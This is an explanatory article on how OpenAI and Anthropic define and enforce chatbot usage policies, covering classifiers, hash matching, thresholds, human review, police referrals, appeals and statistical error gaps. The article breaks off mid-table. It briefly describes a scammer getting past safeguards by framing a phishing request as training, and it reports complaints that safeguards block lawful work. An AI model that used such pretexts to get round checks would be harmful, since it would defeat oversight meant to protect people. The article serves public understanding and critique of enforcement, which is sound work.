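# Enforcing AI Chatbot Usage Policies, and Whether Enforcement Is Biased

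## What AI companies forbid, and for whom they make exceptions

A usage policy is a company's published list of what people may and may not do with its AI products. Everyone who uses OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT or Anthropic's chatbot Claude agrees to one, as do businesses that build these companies' models into their own software. Many of the rules resemble those of a social network, with bans on harassment, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. But the rules for chatbots also cover what people type in private and what they later do with the answers. To enforce these rules, companies train the chatbots to refuse some requests, run automated classifiers over conversations, have staff review suspicious cases, and warn or ban account holders.

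Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. OpenAI's text is shorter and often covers a whole field of conduct in a few words, where Anthropic's adds long lists of examples. Anthropic applies its policy to anyone who submits text to its models, including through another company's product that contains Claude, so a person chatting with a shop's online assistant may be subject to rules she has never seen.

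OpenAI once required developers to submit each application for review and approval before launch, according to its policy's changelog, which goes back to February 2021. In October 2022 the company stopped making them wait for approval. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it dropped registration too and turned to monitoring by "a combination of automated and manual methods". OpenAI now requires advance permission only for a few sensitive uses. For all other uses, a rule's practical effect depends on which conversations the monitoring flags.

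AI companies currently have three kinds of rules. Some prohibit a use for everyone, some allow it under certain conditions, and some allow it only for customers the company has approved.

### Bans that apply to everyone

The clearest bans cover the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid making abuse material, whether or not it is AI-generated, and both forbid grooming, sextortion and sexual roleplay that involves minors. Anthropic counts everyone under 18 as a child, regardless of the law where the user lives. OpenAI reports what it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and Anthropic reports to "relevant authorities".

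OpenAI's policy addresses weapons in a single line, which forbids developing, procuring or using conventional, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Anthropic has separate rules against designing explosives, writing software for targeting or fire control, mounting weapons on drones, and altering a biological agent so that it spreads more easily or resists treatment.

The companies' fraud rules show the same difference in style. OpenAI lists deceit, fraud, scams, spam and impersonation in one line, while Anthropic names phishing sites, forged identity papers, pyramid schemes and abusive debt collection. Anthropic also has a new section on deceptive campaigns. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic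 already prohibited this, but the rules were spread across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. One clause of the new section forbids creating networks of websites that falsely appear independent in order to influence the answers search engines and AI systems give. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) highlights this clause for marketers.

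Anthropic's and OpenAI's bans differ in places. Anthropic forbids sexually explicit writing, including erotic chats between consenting adults. OpenAI's policy forbids sexual violence, intimate content made without consent and anything sexual that involves minors, but has no general ban on erotica for adults. OpenAI bars real-money gambling, which Anthropic's list does not name. A romance novelist and a betting firm would therefore each find one company stricter than the other, even if both companies enforced their rules correctly.

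### High-stakes uses and their conditions

A second group of rules covers decisions about whether someone gets a home, a loan or medical treatment. OpenAI forbids customers to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and lists twelve such areas, including housing, employment, credit, insurance, medicine and migration. A lender may use the model to summarise a loan application, but may not use it to reject the applicant without human review. OpenAI also bars tools that give other people tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

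Anthropic's conditions are longer and cover eleven areas that largely overlap with OpenAI's. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or anyone acts on it. Where the law requires a licence for the work, the reviewer must hold one. The customer must also tell the affected individual that AI helped produce the advice or decision. For machinery that can injure people, such as vehicles, presses or infusion pumps, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and safety limits that work independently of the model.

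These duties do not cover general information, so Claude may explain how a treatment works or what a tenancy law provides without a reviewer. Anthropic also waives prior review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual: paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting a health service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial or conditional approval does not qualify. The waiver does not cover loans or tenancies, so a landlord who uses Claude to judge applicants needs a qualified reviewer even to accept one.

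Anthropic has changed the scope of the conditions from year to year. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) limited them to outputs that reach consumers and exempted dealings between businesses. The 2026 text applies them to anyone who uses the model for such a recommendation. Journalism, however, is no longer on the high-risk list, as Rijo reported.

Companies will find these conditions hard to enforce from a transcript. A request to rank forty job applicants looks the same whether a trained recruiter will review the ranking or a script will send out the rejections. Whoever enforces the rule has to infer which is the case from context, such as the type of account or what the user writes about her work. In principle, this favors people who describe their profession in the expected terms.

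Companies may also apply different kinds of rules to the same use. Anthropic forbids all customers from using its AI to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence. OpenAI lists law enforcement among the areas that need human review, and also requires the customer to get its approval.

### Exceptions, and who can get them

OpenAI grants exceptions, which it calls "OpenAI-approved use", case by case to "specific partners". It first reviews the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards in place and the partner's compliance commitments. OpenAI may ask for written terms, and the approval covers only that partner, that use and those conditions. Work for national security, intelligence or law enforcement always needs approval. So does any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, a requirement that OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies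 update* (2026) lists among the changes. Even with approval, a security agency must keep human judgement over the use of force and may not use the models for mass domestic surveillance.

One of Anthropic's two routes consists of its Cyber Verification Program and its Life Sciences Verification Program, through which users apply for adjusted safeguards. In cybersecurity, Anthropic forbids people to look for security flaws in computer systems without the owner's authorisation. It expressly allows testing one's own systems, authorised work on other people's, and bug bounties, in which a company invites outsiders to find its flaws. A penetration tester, who attacks a client's network under contract to find its weak points, therefore breaks no rule. Anthropic's real-time safeguards may block her anyway, presumably because requests for help with authorised and criminal attacks can look identical.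 The company acknowledges that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". Verification gives her smoother access to work the policy already permits, while an unverified colleague doing the same lawful work may still be blocked.

The other route to an exception is a contract. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. In 2026 this arrangement broke down in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the events on the later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed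 his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that the use of Claude in the department's systems posed a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

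The courts have so far split. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the two designations as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rested on a different law. The majority thought the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Defense News. Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,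 thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The judges in the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of a military operation. Many ordinary users have the same complaint on a smaller scale, that a safeguard stops them while they are doing something lawful. But the Pentagon could demand new terms and then punish the supplier that refused them, while a freelance security tester can only fill in a form to request an exception.

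It is hard for outsiders to establish who can qualify for an exception. OpenAI weighs a partner's compliance commitments and may want written terms, which are easier for an organisation with lawyers to provide than for a lone researcher or a small charity. Anthropic refers applicants to eligibility criteria that differ by programme. Neither company's usage policy gives the number of applicants, their countries and institutions, or the share rejected. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether approval depends on the risk of the work or the size of the applicant. Anthropic also forbids access to Claude in breach of its Supported Regions Policy, which lists the countries it serves, so a biologist anywhere else has no permitted way to use Claude or join the Life Sciences Verification Program.

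### How much the wording leaves open

Even users who need no exception have to work out what a rule means, and the two companies' rules on political campaigning differ considerably. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a page of guidance on its policy, defines the forbidden activity as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. The ban applies to all users, including those who don't work for a campaign. OpenAI says the ban is meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

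Anthropic once had a broader ban than this, on all campaign and lobbying content. It dropped that ban in 2025 after users said, by Anthropic's account, that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The replacement prohibited deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters. In November 2026 the company relaxed the rule again, and according to Rijo, campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. The section on democratic processes now deals mainly with concealment, falsehood and interference with voting.

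| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a speech that a candidate will deliver | Allowed | No rule against it |
| Writing campaign emails tailored to groups of voters | Forbidden, even if a person reviews them first | No blanket ban, but automated mass messages must not conceal their artificial origin |
| Choosing which voter receives which message | Forbidden | No blanket ban since 12 November 2026, though privacy rules still apply |
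| Running a campaign chatbot that talks to voters | Forbidden | Allowed if the chatbot discloses that it is an AI |
| Faking an endorsement by a real politician | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Each approach leaves a different question to whoever applies it. OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled". A volunteer can ask for five slogans to shout at a rally, but she may break the rule if she asks for the same five as social media posts. It is even less clear what counts as implied advocacy. A tenants' group that asks for a series of posts on rising rents in a month when rent control is on the ballot might or might not be breaking the rule. Anthropic's reviewers have less need to count messages, but they must decide whether a statement about a candidate or a party's policies is "false or misleading", often while the two sides of a campaign are disputing it. That requires taking a position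 on the facts, which judging scale does not, so it exposes the company more directly to the charge of taking sides.

Anthropic's new rule on cruelty to its models depends almost entirely on judgement. The policy itself contains only a one-line ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, and the qualifications are in the announcement of 8 October. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the company limited the rule there to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The company exempted ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and testing or research.

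Suppose someone spends an hour verbally abusing a character Claude is playing. He may be drafting a horror story, rehearsing a confrontation with a violent parent, or amusing himself. His messages could be the same in all three cases, and the outcome may depend on whether he mentions a purpose. The consequence would probably be mild. In *Can you get banned for insulting Claude?* (2026), The News International expected that Claude would simply stop replying, though it warned readers not to rule out action against their accounts. Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end conversations in August 2025, as a last resort after repeated refusals and attempts to change the subject. According to Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026), the company has published no figures on how often the models use this ability, so outsiders cannot check whose conversations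 end this way.

### False flags, misses and three meanings of bias

Enforcement errors are either false flags, where a company marks a permitted use as a violation, or misses, where it fails to mark a real violation. When a safeguard stops the penetration tester despite her contract, the block is in effect a false flag, even though Anthropic does not hold it against her. A miss occurs when a swindler gets a convincing phishing page by calling it a training exercise.

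Rates matter more than counts in comparisons between groups. The rate of false flags is the share of permitted uses that the company marks as violations, and the rate of misses is the share of violations that it leaves unmarked. Permitted uses usually far outnumber violations. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules, a ratio of roughly 250 to one. If a system wrongly marked one in a hundred of the permitted election conversations, its false flags would outnumber the violations. Anthropic's own tool produced these figures, so they exclude any violations it missed.

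Both definitions assume that somebody knows the right answer. The answer is seldom in doubt for child sexual abuse material, but careful readers may disagree about whether messaging is "scaled" or cruelty is "needless". When they do, whether a flag was false depends on whose reading of the rule is used.

People who call enforcement biased may be making any of three complaints. One is that a rule burdens some groups more than others, even when the company applies it without mistakes. OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages burdens a first-time candidate without copywriters more than a party that employs them. Anthropic's regional limits exclude people because of where they live. Better detection would not help either group, because they object to the rule itself.

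A rule may be fair to everyone, yet its enforcement may produce more false flags or misses for one group than for another, a difference known as an error gap. For example, two nurses might ask the same permitted question about a fatal dose of a drug, and the chatbot might refuse only the one who writes in dialect. Or a classifier might catch threats in English but miss them in Hausa, leaving the people targeted by the Hausa threats with less protection. These gaps can arise without anyone intending them. Anthropic forbids its users to discriminate by race, religion, gender, caste, disability and other attributes, but neither company promises in its usage policy that its own enforcement will be equally accurate across such groups.

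The remaining complaint is that access to exceptions or appeals is unequal. OpenAI invites users to appeal if they think it has made a mistake, and both companies let some customers apply for wider permissions. Even if two groups were wrongly flagged at the same rate, one might fare better because it has the time, language skills and institutional backing to get a decision reversed or obtain approval beforehand.

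Each complaint requires different evidence. Anyone can study unequal burden by reading the published rules and asking whom they affect. To measure an error gap, a researcher needs test cases with known answers or a sample of independently checked real decisions. Unequal access would show up in records of applications and appeals, which the companies hold.

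## How a suspected violation is detected, reviewed and punished

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot what dose of an opioid painkiller would kill a 60-kilogram adult. She wants to check a prescription's safety margin, but she doesn't mention her job or the patient. Someone planning a suicide or a poisoning could type the same sentence. Anthropic forbids requests for methods of suicide, and OpenAI forbids the use of its services to facilitate suicide or violence, but both companies allow factual questions on dangerous subjects. Whether her question breaks a rule depends on a purpose she hasn't stated, which a machine or a person has to infer at each later stage.

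Most of what outsiders know about these stages comes from the companies' own documents, which describe official procedure, and practice can differ widely from it. OpenAI tells EU users that they can report harmful content through a web form. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the reporting system after posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and talking to ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. CCDH published the result under the title *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

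### The chatbot's own reply

The chatbot first decides whether to answer the nurse's question. Anthropic trains Claude on a set of written principles and on human reviewers' judgements of its replies. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), this training is meant to teach the model why some content is harmful instead of having it memorise a list of banned topics. The company took advice on self-harm from ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that this was meant to stop Claude from refusing such conversations outright or misreading the user's intent.

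According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to discuss violence for factual, historical or preventive reasons but to leave out operational detail. The nurse might therefore get the figure, only a description of overdose symptoms, a crisis line number or a flat refusal. If she gets only the symptoms, she may not realise that the chatbot has refused part of her request.

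Earlier messages can change the reply. OpenAI announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) that it had updated ChatGPT to pick up signs of risk that emerge gradually. Ten minutes of earlier questions about infusion pumps would help the nurse, while ten minutes of complaints about a terrible month could count against her.

ChatGPT's answers also depend on whether OpenAI thinks a user is under 18, which it estimates from behaviour and other signals. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI announced on 30 October that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless. An adult mistaken for a teenager can prove their age through Persona, an outside firm. OpenAI also announced limits on the detail ChatGPT gives any user about past mass attacks,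 whatever their reason for asking. Applying the same limits to everyone leaves less room for bias in guessing people's motives, but it also keeps the detail from historians and journalists.

### How the detectors work

The companies also run automated checks separate from the chatbot's reply. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists and "other automated systems". Anthropic describes classifiers and hash matching.

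Hash matching finds copies of images already identified as illegal. Software computes a short string of characters, the hash, from each uploaded file and looks it up in a database of hashes of known child abuse images. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, but a perceptual hash changes only slightly when someone resizes or lightly edits the picture, so the software can count any hash within a set distance of a known one as a match. Neither type can recognise a new image, so companies also need a classifier that estimates whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse, which is much less certain than matching a known image.

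Hash matching produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and the classifier for new material produced 2,018, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). OpenAI said in its EU transparency report for 2024 that it ran both kinds of check on every image and video uploaded to its consumer services, using tools from the child protection organisation Thorn. When the classifier flagged a file as possible abuse, the company temporarily removed it and a human moderator decided whether it was illegal.

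The nurse has uploaded no image, so hash matching does not affect her, but a blocklist might. The simplest kind is a list of words, phrases or web addresses that software searches for exactly as written. If "lethal dose" were on the list, the software would flag the nurse, a toxicology student and a crime writer, but miss a poisoner who misspelled the phrase. OpenAI does not publish its blocklists.

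Guard models are more flexible. A guard model is a language model that takes a written policy and a message or conversation, and returns a label, such as "violation", or a score. Anthropic's classifiers are "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models". A prompted model receives the rules as instructions, so staff can change what it flags by editing them. A fine-tuned model has had extra training, usually on examples labelled by people or other models, and tends to reproduce the labellers' judgments about what counts as a violation. Anthropic can run several classifiers on the same conversation, each for one type of harm. The self-harm classifier might flag the nurse's question even if the violence classifier does not.

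OpenAI offers developers a similar tool, the Moderation API, which checks text and images for content such as harassment, self-harm and violence. In 2024 the company used a specially trained version on several parts of its service, including GPTs, the customised chatbots that users built for others, and conversations that users shared by link.

The system flags a text when its classifier score is at or above a threshold the company has set. One common way to get the score is to ask a language model whether the text breaks the rule and take the probability it assigns to "yes".

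In an invented example, an explicit request for help with suicide scores 0.90, the nurse's question scores 0.62, and a veiled request from someone who is suicidal scores 0.55. With a threshold of 0.8, the system flags only the explicit request and misses the veiled one. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags all three, including the nurse's harmless question. Any threshold low enough to flag the veiled request also flags the nurse's question, because her question has the higher score. The company has to accept one of the two errors unless it improves the classifier or gives it more context.

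Neither company publishes its thresholds, and Anthropic can change them for individual users. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced safety filters", which make the detection models more sensitive for people who repeatedly violate its policies. The company lifts them after a period with few or no violations. Two people could therefore send the same message and only one of them get a reply. If the nurse works in toxicology and the system has wrongly flagged her before, those flags may have lowered the threshold for her messages and made another false flag more likely. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters can produce false positives and false negatives.

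OpenAI's EU report for 2024 includes a rare figure on accuracy. In September 2024, the company released a version of its moderation model that did 42% better on an internal test, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the system flags. The curve plots one against the other at every possible threshold for flagging, and a larger area means a better overall trade-off. The 42% figure doesn't show how often the system wrongly flags people at the threshold OpenAI uses. The company also reported improvement in 98% of the languages it tested, with much of the gain outside English.

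Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they give a verdict, so they can take more of the circumstances into account. If a suspicious question followed several others about infusion pumps, such a model might infer that the user probably works in a hospital. The extra steps take time and computing power, which matters for a company like Anthropic, whose classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (word fragments). The obvious solution is to run a classifier that needs little computing power on everything and send only doubtful cases to a reasoning model, but OpenAI does not explain how it divides the work. A reasoning model also depends largely on what users write about themselves, so someone planning a poisoning could mislead it by claiming to be a nurse.

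### Blocks and hidden instructions

When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a message in real time, the company can stop Claude from replying, which it says it does in a narrow set of cases. Or it can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that Claude receives along with the conversation. Anthropic gives suspected spam and malware as examples of when it steers replies. If it steered the answer to the nurse, she would probably notice only that Claude had become more guarded, and she couldn't tell whether the model or a classifier was responsible.

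Anthropic says that a block alone does not indicate a violation, but this assurance means little if blocks have further consequences. The company does not say whether a block counts towards the record that triggers enhanced filters or a warning, or whether staff first check that the block was justified.

OpenAI is more open about one such link. Under changes it announced in October, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. Constantin reported that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens in several chats. A novelist who spends weeks on a murder scene could lose access this way without breaking a rule.

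### From a message to an account

Both companies judge accounts as well as individual messages, because a swindler may send a thousand messages that each look harmless. They look for patterns of behaviour that suggest misuse, and the evidence can include more than what was typed into a chat.

In 2024 OpenAI had an automated system that tracked each account's violations and warned users that the company might close their accounts. Anthropic uses what it calls hierarchical summarisation to look for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer and for harmful cyber activity. A model summarises each interaction, and a further analysis looks for suspicious patterns across the summaries. This can expose a large influence campaign that no single conversation would reveal, but a summary may leave out the sentence that made a request legitimate. Anthropic also compares accounts with typical patterns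 of use, for example to spot sudden spikes in activity. A nurse who rarely uses Claude and then asks three hundred questions about drugs the weekend before an exam might stand out for the spike alone.

Many people can share one account. Anthropic bases its warnings to business customers on thresholds for their entire API account, through which their software sends requests to Claude. If a hospital offers its staff a drug information assistant built on Claude, hundreds of nurses' questions may count towards the same total. Anthropic invites but does not require developers to attach a scrambled identifier for each end user, so that it can trace violations more precisely. It also suggests that developers warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders themselves. A nurse whose own account is in good standing can still lose access through her employer, because Anthropic sometimes pauses an entire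 organisation for "unusual activity".

Some grounds for a ban are unrelated to the content of a conversation. Anthropic bans people for creating an account from a country it does not serve. It also forbids users to get around a ban with a second account, let a banned person use their account, or pay with a stolen card. OpenAI may deactivate an account because the user shared a password or failed to complete an identity check, and may suspend one it thinks someone has hijacked. In Italy, customers have 60 days to verify their age before OpenAI disables their account.

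These signals can be wrong too. After a ban for violence, OpenAI aims to close the user's other accounts and stop her from opening new ones. OpenAI describes this procedure without explaining how it works out which accounts belong to the same person. If it relied on a shared device or network address, two nurses who use the same computer on a ward could look like one user. A foreign payment card or a connection routed through another country could also cast doubt on where someone lives. Such errors would mostly affect migrants, travellers and people who share equipment, regardless of what they wrote.

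### Human review and the standard of proof

OpenAI gives its fullest account of human review in its April 2026 post on violence. When its systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff assess the exchange in light of the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may find a violation, pass the case on for closer review or dismiss it. The company says it involves people because automated systems can pick up worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". In the nurse's case, a reviewer could look at the questions about infusion pumps and dismiss the case.

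It is less clear how often a person reviews a suspected violation. OpenAI's post says that people assess flagged cases, while the company's general moderation page says only that its team "may review flagged content". Its EU report for 2024 says that the violations that could lead to termination were "typically" the result of manual review. The differences may reflect the type of violation, since threats of violence probably get more attention than spam. But a user cannot tell from these documents whether a person will examine her case before she loses her account. Anthropic says that it combines automated systems with human review, but does not specify which decisions need a person.

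Both companies leave out much of what an outsider would need to judge the quality of their reviews. OpenAI reports that it trains reviewers on its policies and has internal experts check their work, but it doesn't say in the April post or the 2024 report which languages the reviewers read. If the nurse writes in Tagalog, her reviewer might be a native speaker or might depend on a machine translation. The companies also don't disclose how long reviewers spend on a case or whether they see the classifier's score first, which might sway them.

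The companies also use several different phrases for how sure they must be before they act.

| Where the wording appears | When the company may act |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | It suspects that a user "may have violated" the policy |
| Anthropic, help page on warnings | It believes that a user's prompts are violating the policy |
| Anthropic, transparency page | It learns that a user has violated its rules |
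| OpenAI, usage policies | It reasonably believes that withholding access is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else |
| OpenAI, post on violence | It determines that a "bannable offense has occurred" |

Anthropic needs much less evidence to suspect a violation than to learn of one. Its transparency page dates from July 2026 and its current policy from November, so the company may have lowered its standard of evidence in between, or its writers may not have compared the two texts. The difference would matter to the nurse, because her question is plainly grounds for suspicion, but someone would have to find out why she asked it to learn that she had broken a rule. The phrase in OpenAI's usage policies is more about protection than guilt, and it could justify cutting off a user the company considers dangerous even if she had broken no rule. Neither company says in numbers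 how certain it must be, or whether a permanent ban needs stronger evidence than a warning.

### Warnings, suspensions and bans

Anthropic's policy allows it to warn users, slow down or limit their access, suspend them or close their accounts. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, noted that the November 2026 version added warnings to the list of penalties. OpenAI can also stop a user from sharing a conversation or hide a custom GPT from the public. When it chooses a penalty, it considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. It has a "zero-tolerance policy" for attempts to use its tools to help commit violence, under which it bans users as soon as it has established the offence.

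A warning leaves the account open. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes it as an opportunity for users to change what they do, and says further violations may lead to restrictions or a permanent ban. OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users of an enforcement action with details and reasons. If the warning named only a broad category such as self-harm, the nurse would have to guess which message caused it and might stop asking about drug safety altogether.

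The labels also affect what outsiders can learn from published figures. OpenAI counted warnings as suspensions of service, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, and counted each action separately when one piece of content led to several. Its suspension total therefore includes warnings to people who never lost access.

### When a company calls the police

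OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It doesn't require the user to have named a target, a method and a time, because it considers that someone may pose a danger without discussing all three. After the first human review, staff escalate cases that show signs of potentially serious real-world harm. OpenAI then investigates more closely, using "structured criteria" to assess the level of risk and consulting mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases.

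The response therefore depends largely on how a reviewer interprets the nurse's question. If he thinks she is suicidal, the procedure points towards crisis lines and encouragement to seek help. If he thinks she means to poison a patient, she could be reported to the police. A single question would probably not be enough for that, but one combined with angry messages about a particular patient might be.

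The flexible criteria should reduce missed referrals, which OpenAI has reason to worry about. It flagged and banned the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but judged that the case did not meet its standard for a referral to the police. This account comes from oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, which cites CBS News. Detection and review had worked, but the decision not to refer the case was an error. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised that the company had not alerted the police.

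More referrals also mean more opportunities for false alarms. When OpenAI first described its practice, Futurism asked how the company would find a user's exact location and what would stop someone from typing threats in another person's name to send armed police to that person's home. OpenAI did not answer either question in its April post. Futurism complained in *Too Little, Too Late* that the company had still not explained its system in detail.

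OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but it did not disclose which countries they went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). In one case Rijo describes, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic tag. He denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed and not ChatGPT's replies, which would leave investigators with half of the conversation.

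Anthropic also reports users to the police, but the public knows less about how it decides. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases from 2026. On a Friday in August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company banned him and called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. He said he had been joking, and as of early September he faced no charges. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged her messages, staff read them because they were so severe, and the company reported her. She faces a felony charge, and according to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

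Brinsa criticises Anthropic for not publishing who makes such decisions, how quickly they must act or what threshold they apply, but he does not argue that the company should have kept quiet in either case. Both users offered an innocent explanation only afterwards, so staff had to decide from text alone whether they were reading a threat, a joke or a private outburst. They could easily read the same words differently depending on dialect, sense of humour or what they assumed about the writer.

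OpenAI reports child abuse through a separate channel, and far more often. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for the first half of 2026. Authorities can also request user data from the company. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) discloses data in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. In such cases the suspicion usually begins outside the company, so an investigation at the nurse's hospital might uncover her question even if no classifier had flagged it.

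### How to appeal

Users who think a company has made a mistake can appeal. At Anthropic, a banned user has to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. The Safeguards team, which also runs the detection systems, then investigates. A user who has only received a warning sends an email instead, and a member of a paused organisation can click a button to request a review. Anthropic tells people who appeal that replies are taking longer than usual. The company reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026.

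In May 2026, OpenAI took appeals by email or through its support service. By 29 July, when it updated the Italian edition of its page on transparency and content moderation, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), it was directing users to an appeals form. OpenAI asks users to follow the link in their ban notice if they have one, and to give their user and organisation numbers and any relevant context. It asks those who suspect that someone hijacked their account to add the dates and the details of any card charges they don't recognise. OpenAI's 2024 report stated that a person reviews appeals against terminations. The company also warns that it may act against users who misuse the complaints process.

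The nurse could make a reasonable case by explaining her job, describing the prescription and perhaps attaching proof of registration. But OpenAI promises only that it "may" give reasons, and without them she might defend her question about opioids when the real problem was an unfinished identity check. Neither company's instructions set a deadline for a decision, guarantee a different reviewer, or explain what would persuade that reviewer to reverse a ban.

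The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, also lets some users challenge certain moderation decisions through the company's own complaints system and then take the dispute to an independent body. They may struggle to find one that accepts chatbot cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists the services it covers as Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Anthropic considers that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act, so a Claude user would first have to establish that it covers their conversation.

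## How one rule can produce unequal errors

An appeal can correct one mistaken flag, but showing whether a system makes more mistakes about some people than about others requires comparing error rates across many users. A classifier can apply the same policy and threshold to two groups and still wrongly flag one more often than the other. Much of the theory that explains this comes from American criminal justice, where courts use statistical scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

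### Three rates, and the effect of rarity

As formulas, the two error rates and precision are:

- false-flag rate = false flags ÷ all permitted chats
- miss rate = missed violations ÷ all violations
- precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

Users who have done nothing wrong have the most reason to care about the false-flag rate, while reviewers checking flags care more about precision, which depends heavily on how common violations are.

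Suppose one chat in a thousand breaks a rule. A classifier catches 95% of these violations and wrongly flags one permitted chat in a thousand. In a million chats, it makes 950 correct flags and 999 false ones. It classifies about 99.9% of the chats correctly, yet more than half of its flags are wrong because permitted chats far outnumber violations.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, expresses this as a likelihood ratio, which is the share of violations that a system flags divided by the share of permitted cases that it flags. If 1% of cases are violations, the ratio must reach 99 before half of the flags are correct. At 0.1% it must reach 999, and the classifier above has a ratio of 950. Violations of Anthropic's election rules make up about 0.002% of conversations, so the ratio there must reach about 50,000. The requirement follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for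 updating a probability on new evidence, so it applies to human judges as much as to software. Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores does not help, because the same people remain above the threshold.

Real detectors can fall far short of these ratios. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that check the citations in research papers. If 2% of citations were bad, about 24 of every 25 citations GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. This implies that the model was only about twice as likely to flag a bad citation as a sound one.

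### How a twofold gap becomes sixfold

The figures below split the users into two groups. They are invented, and they assume that every flag a reviewer doesn't clear leads to a penalty.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Violations (0.1% of chats) | 9,000 | 1,000 |
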